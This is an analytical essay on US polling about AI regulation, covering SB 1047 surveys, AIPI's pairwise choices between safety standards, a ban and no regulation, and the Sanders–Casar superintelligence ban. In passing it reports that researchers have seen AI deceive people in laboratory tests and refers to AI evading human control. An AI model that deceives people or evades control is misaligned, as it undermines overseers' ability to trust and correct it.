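AIPI polled again in early August and found 65% support and 25% opposition. Colson, in AIPI's *Poll*, called this an "undeniable public mandate" for the strict version of the bill. Wiener then weakened the bill, and a late-August AIPI poll found 70% support. By Colson's reasoning, that result would also be a mandate for the weaker version. More likely, most respondents liked the idea of safety tests and liability, which both versions contained.

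Colson had somewhat better evidence in the answers about particular provisions. For example, 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred the AI company Anthropic's approach of holding companies liable only afterwards. But respondents judged one provision at a time, and a legislature has to find enough votes for a whole bill.

The July poll is more revealing on this point because AIPI also asked the same people what their politicians should do. Although 59% supported the bill, only 52% thought Newsom should sign it and only 47% thought their state legislators should vote for it. Opposition fell too, and the share who were unsure rose from 22% on the bill itself to 38% on the legislators' vote. A mandate is supposed to be an instruction to representatives to pass the bill, but at least a fifth of the bill's supporters did not give one.

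### Wording that both sides accepted

The September poll of 1,018 likely voters is the best of the group. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, calls it an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together. Each side knows which phrases would hurt it and has a reason to remove them. Colson is unlikely to have accepted "state bureaucrats", for example. Opponents in the agreed question argue that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which developers release for others to download and modify. They no longer accuse anyone of fear mongering. Colson and Ball settled the wording beforehand, so neither could easily blame it for a disappointing result.

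Their agreement was limited. AIPI's headline used the most favorable of the three main results, and Ball was just one critic; others had different objections. The agreed description also left out the $100 million threshold and the fact that the attorney general would have to wait until harm was at least imminent. Both facts might have reassured doubters, so including them could have raised support.

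On the first question, which already included a short argument from each side, 62% supported SB 1047 and 25% opposed it. Respondents then read more of the case for and against, and 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. After the pollster named prominent people and groups on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents, while 19% were unsure. The supporters' lead fell from 37 points at the start to 15 at the end.

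The later questions asked which side respondents agreed with more, so the drop is not quite a fall in support for the bill. Someone can find the critics persuasive and still want the bill. But the answers do suggest that part of the 62% support was weakly held. Among Democrats, 68% favored the bill, 61% agreed more with its supporters, and 50% did after seeing the names on each side. The corresponding figures for Republicans were 53%, 46% and 47%. The named opponents included two well-known Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, while the supporters included Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump. Democrats apparently took the names as a sign of where people like them stood. Voters in a real campaign would hear those names constantly, so the 48% may be a better guide than the 62% to where support for a ballot measure on the bill would have started.

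Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by large margins, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. None of the four main questions had mentioned that objection. Astral Codex Ten says nobody actually wanted to reject the bill for doing too little about small models. In July, though, 25% of Californians had called the bill not aggressive enough and 14% too aggressive. Most of the 25% would presumably still have preferred it to no bill.

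One co-sponsor said in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office that the veto exposed "a dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action". The polls show that Newsom went against what most Californians said they wanted, but not that he lacked the authority to do so, since Californians had elected both him and the legislators he overruled. A year later he signed a narrower law by Wiener that requires AI companies to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, and in September 2026 he signed two bills on independent audits of AI systems. Other states have acted too. In GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026), an Anthropic representative said in July 2026 that Illinois had just adopted the strongest AI safety law.

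### When the direction changes

Because wording changes the results, these polls can't support an argument that needs an exact percentage. Wording does much less to weaken the claim that more people wanted these precautions than opposed them. That held in every version of the pause question and in every SB 1047 question that gave both sides. The one reversal came from a question that gave only the opponents' case and misdescribed who would pay the fines. Even then, 46% were opposed, which is not a majority, and only 21% were strongly opposed.

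A change in wording can erase a majority more easily than a lead over the opposing side. Support for the pause was just 51% in Elsey and Moss's version, and 48% of respondents sided with SB 1047's supporters once they saw the names. A campaigner who says "most people want this" may be relying on a margin of two or three points that a differently worded question would remove.

Wording can change the answers to vaguer questions far more. Monmouth asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 9% expected more good. When Elsey and Moss asked a similar question, 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which might suggest a hostile robot. It also offered fewer answers, so 46% chose equal amounts of good and harm. People seem to have steadier views on whether companies should test a dangerous product than on whether AI is good overall.

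The result can also reverse without any loaded language. Bold Decision asked whether AI policy is "best addressed" at the federal or the state level, and 51% chose federal while 25% chose state. A month later, Colson and Ball asked what should happen if Congress remained inactive, and 47% wanted California to take the lead while 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. Neither question is unfair, and a voter could consistently prefer national rules but want state rules if there were no national ones. Each side could quote an accurate figure for what Californians wanted, because the two questions compared state regulation with different alternatives. AIPI found the same problem in June 2026 when it tested several framings of a ban on superintelligence.

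## Support for a ban depends on the alternative: the June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey

In June 2026 AIPI offered voters three policies on advanced AI, two at a time: mandatory safety standards, a temporary ban on more powerful systems, and no regulation. In one pairing 63% chose the ban and in another only 21% did, although AIPI described it in almost identical words both times.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on June 10 and 11. The respondents came from opt-in panels on the survey marketplace Cint Exchange, so AIPI's margin of error of ±4.2 points is only a rough guide. In 2023 AIPI had YouGov repeat some of its questions word for word to check its methods, and it reports that the answers matched closely.

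The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is not neutral about the answers. In a funding appeal, it describes much of its work as reducing the risk of humanity losing control of AI, and it wants polls to show politicians that voters are on its side. It had received about $2.3 million in twelve months, more than half of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AI safety work. AIPI's founder, Colson, also runs a lobbying group, according to its website. In an older press release, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, AIPI wrote more bluntly that its aim was to "both gauge and shape public opinion".

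These interests are a reason to scrutinize any question where "no regulation" loses. It is less clear whether AIPI would prefer that respondents choose standards or a ban. A group that fears superintelligence might welcome support for a ban, but it is easier to persuade Congress to adopt a policy that looks moderate.

### Three policies, two at a time

"No regulation" meant that AI systems would face no requirements of their own and users would bear all the responsibility for anything illegal they did with them. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build safeguards into their most advanced models against extreme risks, including AI being used to create bioweapons and AI evading human control. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until more research proved such systems safe.

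The first number in each cell is the percentage who chose the policy named first.

| Choice offered | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Standards or a ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
| A ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |

A majority preferred standards to both the ban and no regulation, and preferred the ban to no regulation. The order was the same among each party's voters, and among 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts whom the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked in January 2026 to choose between nearly the same pairs of policies. In AIPI's *Generic Toplines* (2026), standards beat no regulation 81–8 and the ban 64–22, and the ban beat no regulation 62–20.

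Majority preferences among three policies can form a circle. This happens if voters split into three equal groups, where one ranks standards first, then a ban, then no regulation, another ranks a ban first, then no regulation, then standards, and the last ranks no regulation first, then standards, then a ban. Two of the three groups then prefer standards to a ban, two prefer a ban to no regulation, and two prefer no regulation to standards. Whichever policy the government picks, a majority would prefer one specific alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. AIPI's results contain no such circle, so it makes sense to talk about what the majority prefers among these three policies.

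The results also limit how many people can have each policy as their first choice. At most 8% put no regulation first, since only 8% chose it over standards, and at most 21% put the ban first. Since 66% chose standards over the ban and 78% chose standards over no regulation, at least 44% (66 + 78 − 100) chose standards over both.

Voters prefer standards to both other options and prefer the ban to no regulation, so the result for the ban depends on the alternative. They favor outlawing more powerful AI by nearly four to one when the alternative is no regulation, but reject such a law by three to one when the alternative is standards. A pollster who asked about only one of these pairings could therefore truthfully report either support for a ban or opposition to it.

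Sixty-three percent of voters chose the ban over no regulation and 21% chose it over standards, so at least 42% chose it in the first pairing but not the second. They make up at least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation. About 19% were unsure when AIPI offered only the ban and no regulation, compared with 13 or 14% in the other two pairings, as one would expect if the policy many people wanted was missing.

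The wording probably raised support for standards a little. AIPI says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but its full questionnaire shows that these three pairings contained only descriptions of the policies. In three other questions, about safety tests and reviews, AIPI included critics' arguments, and opposition ranged from 13% to 23%. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published results, voters had also just read that there is "a serious risk" of losing control of powerful AI, which probably made them less likely to choose no regulation.

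### How 82% and 21% fit together

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, and 8% disagreed. At least 61% of voters must therefore have agreed with that statement without choosing the ban over standards, which at first seems contradictory.

Acquiescence probably explains part of this. AIPI asked voters to agree or disagree with three statements about control, all worded in the same direction, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. It did not give half the sample the opposite statements, so there is no way to tell how much of the agreement was due to acquiescence.

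Another poll suggests that the habit of agreeing has limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports how 1,004 likely voters rated a long list of principles in February 2026. Seven were about keeping humans in charge, and between 76% and 85% of voters agreed with six of them. The other would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, "with strong public support". On that one, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. People who were agreeing with everything would have agreed with the prohibition as readily as with the rest.

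That item is close to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and includes its demand for public buy-in, which was missing from the positions in the 2025 survey. But it combines two conditions, so people who cared only about safety may have agreed too. Another item asked only whether decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life should require democratic support, and 66% agreed. That is decent evidence that most voters want a say, though it doesn't show what they would decide.

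AIPI's ban was also much stricter than the statement that 82% accepted. The statement applied only to AI smarter than humans, which some voters may have thought was many years away. The ban would have applied to anything more powerful than the systems of June 2026, so it could have stopped the next routine chatbot upgrade. The statement's condition was that companies demonstrate control, while the ban's was that research prove safety, which sounds harder to meet. Voters can also think companies should not do something without wanting it to be a crime.

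The content of the standards option probably matters most. It already required companies to prevent AI from evading human control, so voters who had agreed with the statement could get what they wanted by choosing standards.

Nobody can offer that guarantee for AI yet. In AIPI's summary of the debate, supporters of regulation argue that keeping AI under human control is still "an unsolved problem". A law that required companies to solve it before building anything more powerful would work much like the ban until somebody did. A law that only required them to try would not deliver what the option promised, and respondents couldn't tell which kind of law they were choosing.

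People who choose standards can also support some prohibitions. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80% of American adults support federal authority to block a risky system. Many of the 66% who preferred standards may have assumed that regulators would stop a dangerous system when they found one.

### The same test on data centers

AIPI repeated the experiment with data centers, which companies need to develop and run AI. When voters chose between allowing new data centers in their community with no AI-specific rules and banning new ones, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the data centers came with guardrails on the AI systems inside, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose to allow them. The description of the ban was identical in both questions.

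Support for the data center ban therefore fell by a third, while support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by two-thirds. A likely reason is that rules about AI don't reduce a data center's noise or its use of electricity and water, so people with those worries had little reason to change their answer. The guardrails did include worker retraining, which addresses local concerns about jobs and may have won over some people who cared little about AI safety. Residents in some places have since voted on actual data center bans.

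AIPI's publicity shows how easily a preference between two options can be mistaken for a general view. The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* claims "majority support" for the regulated data center, but support was only 47%. Even in a random sample, a nine-point lead would be only slightly larger than chance could produce after this much weighting. The press release also says that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data center with guardrails, but those figures come from a different question, in which the only alternative was a data center without guardrails. When people could choose to have no data center, only 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans accepted the regulated one.

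### What people would give up

A respondent gives up nothing by choosing one policy over another in a poll, so some pollsters try to make the choice harder by stating a drawback. Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that in 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* describes a similar result from the 2025 Axios Harris poll, in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower and 23% preferred speed despite possible mistakes.

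Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, so most respondents already want the slower development that Gallup's question presented as a drawback. The question also used the word "maintaining" for rules, which makes caution sound like leaving things as they are, and it didn't specify the rules.

Falling behind a rival country is a better test, because most people would dislike it. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, including 37% who rated it 10.

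Most voters still favor caution when a poll mentions China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favored careful development to manage risks and 2 in 10 favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox's pollsters selected people at random from a national voter file and interviewed most of them by telephone, so the result isn't an artifact of volunteer panels. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) found that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, although Republicans were less supportive than Democrats.

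The thought of China does change some minds. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, while 50% still wanted limits. Questions about giving up America's lead may also reduce support for a ban less than intended, because few Americans think the country is ahead. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that only 18% of men and 7% of women thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 31% of men and 41% of women thought China was ahead.

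None of these pollsters asked whether people would support a ban if China kept developing AI. They asked about rules or about caution in general, and a voter who would accept some delay for safety tests might not accept stopping completely while China carried on. In the September AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). These answers hint at people's priorities, but AP-NORC had people rate each goal separately, so nobody had to choose between them.

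### Have voters refused unregulated AI?

AIPI interprets support for the ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". At most a fifth of voters chose the ban as their favorite option, so the claim that they weren't mainly calling for prohibition is well supported. AIPI is also right that people liked no regulation least. It lost every time and never got more than 24% among any party's voters.

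But the answers don't show "refusal" in the sense of withholding permission, because voters compared three hypothetical policies and weren't asked to authorize anything. The "no regulation" option also didn't describe existing policy. California already had an AI safety law, and AIPI told voters in its questionnaire that the federal government was working with AI companies to test advanced models before release. AIPI never asked voters to choose between a ban and the existing mix of state laws and voluntary tests, the choice that would come closest to showing whether they reject what companies are doing now.

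In one sense, AIPI's interpretation also undersells the ban. Voters can have standards only if Congress passes them, and it still had not by the end of October, when *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described the lack of federal AI laws. If Congress never does, most voters prefer a ban among the remaining options, and that preference is real even though a ban is their second choice. A campaigner for a ban can fairly quote the 63% if she says what the alternative was, but she can't use it against a politician who is proposing standards.

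All three pairings leave out most of what opponents would say in a real campaign. AIPI's report mentions the arguments that AI is speeding up drug discovery, giving more people access to legal and medical expertise and helping small businesses grow, and that early rules would sacrifice these gains. Voters read none of this before choosing. They also didn't learn who would decide whether a system was "more powerful" than existing ones, what would count as proof of safety, or how the government would catch a company that broke the law. A ban that depends on proof of safety could last for decades, much longer than "for the time being" suggests.

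Leaving out costs and enforcement raises support for both standards and the ban when the alternative is no regulation. It is harder to say which it favors when people choose between them. A ban would have larger costs than standards, so I expect a fuller description to reduce the ban's 21% more than the standards' 66%. Telling people that nobody yet knows how to guarantee control could have the opposite effect.

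Rival countries are a bigger problem for a ban than for standards, because a ban would stop American developers entirely while foreign ones continued. The usual answer is an international agreement, but support for that is weaker. When AIPI asked about sharing safety standards with other countries, and included the objection that adversaries like China would continue without restrictions, 55% were in favor and 26% against. Republicans favored shared standards 49% to 33%. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% wanted it to act independently (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Neither question proposed that every country stop building more powerful AI, which would be far harder to negotiate than shared standards.

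## Polls on the Sanders–Casar bill and other surveys of autumn 2026

For its June 2026 poll, AIPI had to write its own ban on more powerful AI, but by September pollsters could ask voters about an actual bill. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Six days later the progressive polling firm Data for Progress released a poll in which 68% of likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

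### What the bill would do

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, proposes to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. The agency would then review advanced systems, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them. The United States would use treaties and export controls to stop anyone abroad from building superintelligence.

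The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Including AI that only matches people makes the ban much broader. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, the bill as first described might have outlawed Astra. The bill itself, which the sponsors unveiled on September 23, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. That definition would leave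 human-level systems to the temporary pause.

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions. This is a second way the bill could reach existing systems, since researchers have already seen AI deceive people in laboratory tests. A regulator who took the clause literally might have to ban some models that people use now. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

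Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, signed on in support of the bill. ITIF (2026) called it "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, productivity and lower costs for families. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger of superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Members of Congress also had a much milder option. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 3. It would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

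The Sanders–Casar bill had no number yet when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on less sweeping rules. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

### The Data for Progress poll

Common Dreams reports the poll's results without the question's wording and doesn't mention whether voters heard any arguments against the bill, so the 68% is hard to interpret. In the polls on California's SB 1047, support was about 77% when the question described the bill favorably and about 60% when it gave both sides' arguments. Either kind of question could plausibly produce a result of 68%.

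How superintelligence is described also matters. According to Common Dreams, the ban would apply to programs that both surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. The sponsors' definition is broader because it doesn't require resistance to shutdown. Voters who read something like the Common Dreams version were judging a ban on machines that almost anyone would find frightening.

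Unless Data for Progress had advance notice of the bill, it interviewed more than 1,300 people within six days of the announcement. Yet 93% of them took a side. Few can have had a settled opinion of the bill, which its sponsors had not finished presenting. They were probably applying their general attitudes to a brief description, as respondents did with the Monetary Control Act. Those attitudes may be real, but they would probably have produced a similar result for a rather different bill.

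The poll also asked for a single answer on two policies, a pause until regulators were ready and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Voters who supported only one had to accept or reject both. The 68% therefore does not measure support for the ban alone, which could be higher or lower.

The result can be reconciled with AIPI's survey, in which only 21% of voters preferred a ban to mandatory safety standards, because the two proposals differed. AIPI's ban covered everything more powerful than the systems of June 2026, while the Sanders–Casar bill would let companies resume work on most advanced AI under federal rules. Voters who preferred standards in June could support the bill in September because it included standards as well as a ban. The closer comparison is AIPI's choice between a ban and no regulation, in which voters preferred the ban by 63% to 17%.

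Support for halting advanced AI by law was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. The Republican figure warrants some caution, because AP-NORC found later that month that only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The two results don't contradict each other, since the polls sampled different populations and someone can be comfortable with the current pace and still want superintelligence banned. But some of the 63% is probably acquiescence, because agreeing with a reasonable-sounding proposal takes less conviction than saying AI is developing too fast without being shown one.

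Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September, and Mousicos reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined in the survey as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Support for the proposed law was 10 points higher, although one would expect fewer people to want something outlawed than to oppose it, because a person can dislike an activity without wanting to imprison anyone for it. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The pause in the bill may have attracted extra support, or the question may have encouraged it. The 58% figure is the safer one for the narrower question of whether Americans want superintelligence built.

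### Other surveys from the same weeks

The other polls asked about AI more broadly. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although many were also optimistic about scientific advances. A May poll from CBS News (2026) had found the same mixture. In that poll, 71% of adults thought AI companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances and 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power, so at least 49% thought both.

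AP-NORC's September poll is the most useful on politics because it asked a probability panel about the parties and the president as well as the technology. Two other September polls are less neutral or less direct. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) covers a poll for *The Economist* on how serious people think the risks are.

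In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Our World in Data), Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys to check whether results like these depend on the question. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. Fewer people report a positive view when the question offers a middle answer, and only 9% reported one in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys.

| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
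|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, released September 9 | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| CBS News, published September 18 | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Slow it, but not stop it |
| Economist/YouGov, September 18–21 | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
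| AP-NORC, same poll | Which party would handle AI better | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |
| Bryson Gillette, late September | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| Poll for Bores's organization, September | The pace of AI development | Half say too fast |
| Gallup, in Roser's comparison | Views of AI | 9% positive |
| Pew, in Roser's comparison | Feelings about AI | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% chose the middle answer |

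In these surveys, pessimists about AI far outnumber enthusiasts, and hardly anyone wants faster development. The pessimists' lead doesn't depend on how pollsters treat people in the middle. Even if all 37% who chose Pew's middle answer had instead said they were more excited than concerned, the concerned would still have led 52–46. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought the pace of development was too fast, while 35% were satisfied with it or wanted it to be faster.

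The polls differ more on how many people want a slowdown. Half of voters in the Bores poll thought AI was moving too fast, 14 points fewer than in AP-NORC's poll. Democrats and Republicans are also further apart than the 9-point gap on the bill suggests. Labow reports a 22-point gap between them on the pace of AI, and YouGov's poll found a 24-point gap on whether the risks are very serious.

Age patterns also differ between the surveys. In AP-NORC's poll, adults under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than those over 60, whereas opponents of superhuman AI in the 2025 Future of Life Institute survey tended to be older. Opinion may have changed in the year between them. Young people may also be worried about what AI is doing to jobs now, while older people are worried about superhuman AI, which does not exist yet.

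People who want to slow AI without stopping it can consistently support the Sanders–Casar bill only if they think of the pause as a way of slowing down. Under the bill, advanced development would stop completely until the new department finished its rules, which could take years. Pollsters would need to tell respondents this before the results could count as evidence that people accept a long halt.

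At the United Nations that month, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reports. If his supporters start doing the same, respondents to future polls might think a ban on superintelligence means a ban on ordinary chatbots. Pollsters can reduce this confusion by defining the term, as Bryson Gillette did.

All these surveys covered Americans, although the bill aims to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Opinion elsewhere looks different. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled. People who feel positive about AI may still oppose superintelligence, but an American majority can't be evidence of what people in other countries want.

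### Whether leaders have to follow the polls

Sanders treats poll results as instructions to Congress. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reports that he cited a finding that 97% of Americans want rules for AI safety and accused Congress of ignoring them. Agreement that broad can't show that people prefer one bill over another. Some Democrats dismissed his March 2026 proposal for a moratorium on AI data centers as "idiocy", though most of them presumably want rules for AI safety too.

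A more careful claim is that the public has at least told its leaders to slow AI down, by whatever method they choose. Trump has resisted a slowdown, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) attributes this to fear that China would gain an advantage. In his speech at the United Nations, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI and 31% approved. Some of that disapproval comes from general dislike of Trump, since people who dislike a president tend to disapprove of nearly everything he does.

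A person can tell a pollster that AI is developing "too fast" and still doubt that the government would do anything useful about it, so that answer is not quite a request for the government to slow AI down. CBS came closer to asking respondents what they wanted done, and they favored slowing it.

Political scientists distinguish two views of what representatives should do with such an instruction. A delegate acts as constituents wish, while a trustee uses her own judgment on their behalf. Edmund Burke gave the classic defense of the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them. They turned against him, and he withdrew from the city's 1780 election.

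The case for acting as a delegate is unusually good on superintelligence. Experts may estimate the probability of a catastrophe better than voters can, but the people who would bear the risk should decide how large it can be. Trump can't easily say that the public is overruling those who know the technology best, because the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also called for more government oversight. The majority also extends beyond his opponents, since about half of Republicans think AI is moving too fast.

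Someone who wants Trump to use his own judgment could reply that voters have not had to decide what a slowdown should consist of. A president has to choose between measures and consider how China would respond to each. He may have intelligence about Chinese laboratories that no survey respondent has seen. Polls also show that people want several things at once, including American leadership in AI, and somebody has to decide which goals take priority. If voters dislike the result, they can elect someone else.

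Much depends on what the leader and the public disagree about. Suppose Trump agrees with most voters that safety matters more than winning, but believes an American pause would only give the lead to a more reckless developer. He and the public then disagree about facts, and he might be right. Following the polls against his better information could then lead to the outcome the public fears most. He should still publish as much of the evidence as he can. But if he cares more about winning than voters do, his better information doesn't justify overriding them. Pollsters have given voters roughly this choice between safety and winning, and most chose caution even when the question mentioned China.

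His remarks at the United Nations seem closer to the second description, though a politician's speech is poor evidence of his reasoning. Congress is harder to judge. Its members have mostly failed to agree on anything, so they can't claim to have weighed the public's wishes and decided against them.

The argument that voters can remove leaders who misjudge their wishes is also weaker than usual on AI. In the Bores poll, AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. A president who defies a majority on an issue that decides few votes will rarely lose office for it, so his re-election would not show that the public had accepted his judgment.

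### When voters trust neither party

Only 44% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted one party more than the other on AI, while 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. Distrust on that scale weakens the case for letting leaders use their own judgment. A patient who trusts her daughter will give her a broad power of attorney, but a patient who suspects her daughter is careless will want to specify exactly what the daughter may agree to. Similarly, voters who trust neither party have grounds to insist that leaders follow the majority's wishes closely.

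But distrust is also a problem for the majority's wishes, because someone has to carry them out. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a cabinet-level department, whose head the president would choose. If Congress passed the bill now, Trump would nominate the person who decides when the pause ends and which systems are safe to release. Two-thirds of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI. A Democratic president would not start with much more public confidence, given that fewer than a quarter of adults prefer either party on the issue. Voters who supported the bill may have pictured a neutral safety agency, perhaps run by the sort of scientists the bill appoints to a board that could only advise.

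This gives some distrustful voters a reason to prefer a ban to rules. A ban leaves officials less room to make exceptions for favored companies, though officials still have to decide what counts as superintelligence. Other distrustful voters might reasonably oppose the whole bill, because it would give a government they distrust the power to shut companies down. A poll that records only support and opposition can't distinguish either group from people who have no view of the government and just fear or like the technology.

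Voters have not settled on anyone else either. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found little agreement on who should regulate AI (Balara 2025). In the Bores poll, voters of both parties said that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few people would pick the billionaires over themselves, and the answer doesn't show how the public would make the decision. People may also want a say without expecting to get one. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, feared that self-driving trucks would take his job but saw nothing he could do to control the technology.

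## What people do: data center ballots, voting priorities and everyday use of AI

Like Theusch, most people who tell a pollster that AI worries them have no obvious way to act on the worry, and they give up nothing by saying so. The salience objection is that such answers are weak evidence of refusal because they may have little effect on what people do. If people who say they oppose superintelligence keep voting on other issues and keep using chatbots, their opposition may be little more than a passing opinion.

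The objection is serious because a refusal has to be an act or a settled stance, and a stance that never affects what someone does is hard to detect. But people can hold firm views that rarely come up. A patient who would never accept a blood transfusion may not mention it for years, and her doctors would still be wrong to give her one. Low salience is a reason to look for better evidence than poll answers. The midterm elections of November 3, 2026, provided some.

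### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

In July 2026 Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. The most common answer was the government or poor leadership, at 28%. Answers about AI would most likely fall under "advancement of computers/technology", which got less than 0.5%, the equivalent of fewer than six people. That category reached 1% in April, fell back from May to July, and was at 1% in each of the next two surveys Gallup lists, but changes that small could easily be due to chance.

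Some people who worry about AI might have said "jobs" instead, but only 1% mentioned unemployment. Still, this is a demanding test, because Gallup asks about the most important problem today and superintelligence doesn't exist yet. Abortion also got just 1% in July and guns less than 0.5%, though many Americans have firm views on both.

AI ranks low in questions about elections too. In July, Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. Economic issues got 29%, and AI got less than 4%. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centers to be among the three issues that would matter most to voters.

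Many more people choose AI when a pollster mentions it. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues in their vote. Respondents could name several issues, and the percentages for the five that EconoTimes lists add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three. The 35% therefore better measures how many people think AI matters than how many people's votes depend on it.

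| Survey in 2026 | What it asked | AI or technology | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July | Most important problem facing the country, in respondents' own words | Less than 0.5% | Government or poor leadership, 28% |
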